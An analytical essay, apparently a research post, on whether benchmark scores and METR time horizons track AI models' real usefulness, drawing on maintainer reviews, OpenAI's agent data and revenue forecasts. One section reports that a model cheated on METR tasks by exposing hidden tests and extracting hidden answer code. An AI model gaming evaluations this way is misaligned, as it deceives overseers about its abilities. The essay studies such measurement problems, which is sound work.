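The results of two tests can agree because the tests share a flaw. METR's tasks and most benchmarks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. If training improves models mainly at such tasks, benchmark scores and time horizons will rise together while performance on other work lags.

METR has acknowledged these differences. It wrote in its original paper, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, that none of the tasks involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original research,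 METR wrote that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

Benchmark scores and time horizons can also be correlated because both rose over the same years. A model's release date alone would predict its horizon fairly well. A stricter check would be whether, among models released at about the same time, those with unusually high benchmark scores also have unusually long horizons. Replacing the horizon with a measure of completed work would make the check even better.

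### Where the time horizon stops working

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. On its current public tracker, which uses the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, but the difficulties begin below that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice the previous leader's, but nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement was off.

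By June 2026, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) found more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In some submissions, the model included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
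|---|---|---|
| count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle range is almost six years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, so a forecaster can't treat that judgement as fully independent evidence about those benchmarks.

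The growth rate of the horizon seems more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 to 28 hours. METR may also have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

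Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the horizon doubled at the same pace throughout, ability must have grown faster between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

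### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

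In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks call for judgement more like the kind research requires, so they test the second inference more directly than another coding benchmark would. A single low result shows a gap in ability, but only repeated measurements can show whether the gap is growing.

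### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR (2026) made the most direct comparison of a benchmark score with a practical standard, using SWE-bench Verified. It asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 repairs by AI models. The repairs covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

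Maintainers can disagree about acceptable code, so METR also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% got an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 points below their benchmark scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to solve the problem or broke code elsewhere. METR's error margins are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline, which comes from only 47 repairs. The true baseline could be from about 55% to 81%, so an adjusted acceptance rate of 40% could be between 34% and 50%.

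The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the benchmark score.

METR also warns against treating the result as a fixed limit on the models. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a repair after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The study shows that, under these conditions, passing the automatic tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval. It does not settle how useful the models are to a developer who works with them.

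An earlier METR study found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools in early 2025, when the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Those models are now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current tools, but it shows that a model can get a respectable score without saving developers time.

### Agents inside AI companies

Newer evidence comes from AI developers, which use their own models for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

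| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If these figures follow METR's type of curve, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over 2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is close to the pace on METR's tasks, but the October horizon is only about one-twentieth of the 46 hours that the index formula gave GPT-6 Astra.

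Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark-based charts greatly exaggerate the length of task that AI can complete in real research, and that the gap is growing. He notes in particular that the horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the charts predicted. The rough calculation above supports this, putting the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, although both figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the table. Agents may have become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

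Part of the gap in level comes from how human time is measured. METR's human times come from people who don't know the project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well, so a task that counts as 16 hours in METR's figures might count as 4 in OpenAI's. The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates will understate the progress.

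TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures for rising agent activity don't by themselves show faster scientific progress, and that assignments that appear finished can contain mistakes people have to correct.

METR's study of Anthropic also tried to measure the results. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is substantial evidence that the models are useful, but the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the pace comes from Anthropic's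 version of Epoch's index, so the research output is itself measured by benchmark scores.

### The revenue forecasts for 2025

Customers' spending is a measure of usefulness that doesn't come from a test. The AI Digest survey asked for predictions of the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Respondents' median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks, but they expected revenue of $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

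Epoch AI considered several explanations for the low forecasts. Some respondents may have predicted total revenue for the year instead, but only two of the 33 who explained their answers clearly did so. The survey also gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

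This miss counts against the simple claim that benchmark scores rise faster than usefulness, since people who expected rapid progress on benchmarks still expected too little revenue. But revenue can rise without any change in ability, as more companies try existing models or pay in the hope of later benefits. It can also jump when a model becomes reliable enough for customers, even if its scores rise smoothly. The respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

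### Two explanations for rising scores

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has argued that models become impressive as quickly as optimists predict, but useful only as quickly as sceptics do. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and benchmarks need such answers too, so they overrepresent the tasks on which training helps most. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

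The opposing argument is that greater general ability is a simpler explanation for much of the improvement, because scores have risen so widely. Leaked answers can't explain better results on questions that developers have never seen, and Marcus's critique of METR's measure, *The latest AI scaling graph*, acknowledges that METR kept most of its tasks unpublished. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. Training aimed at the test can raise scores on private questions too, but to produce gains across unrelated fields, a developer would need suitable practice for each one.

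The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The breadth of the gains supports the inference that models have improved at checkable tasks in many fields, and the doubts mostly concern the further inference that they have improved at real work. Models can become much better at checkable tasks while only part of that improvement carries over to real work, so the remaining disagreement is about how large that part is and whether it is shrinking.

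Comparing the two trends in percentage points can't settle this. The example below shows acceptable repairs as a share of all tasks under two assumptions:

| Benchmark score | Maintainers always accept half of the passing repairs | The accepted share falls from 50% to 40% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 24% |
| 80% | 40% | 24% |

In the middle column, the gap between the score and usefulness grows from 20 to 40 points even though the relationship between them stays the same. In the last column, the score doubles and usefulness barely moves. A falling acceptance rate among repairs that pass the tests would therefore support the sceptics, while a stable or rising rate would count against them. METR reviewed about 60 passing repairs for most models, which is too few to detect a change of 10 points. With about 200 per model, a change of that size would be twice its standard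 error.

Controlled trials would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign real tasks to developers with an older model, a newer model or no AI, and have reviewers judge the finished work without knowing which group it came from. If newer models with much higher scores saved no more time than older ones, the sceptics would have a strong case. If the savings grew with the scores, especially in work that can't be graded automatically, it would be hard to argue that the scores measure little more than skill at tests. METR's judgement tasks would be an easier check. If time horizons double several more times and METR's staff still find none of the models' evaluation designs useful, that would support the sceptics. A steady rise in useful designs would count against them.
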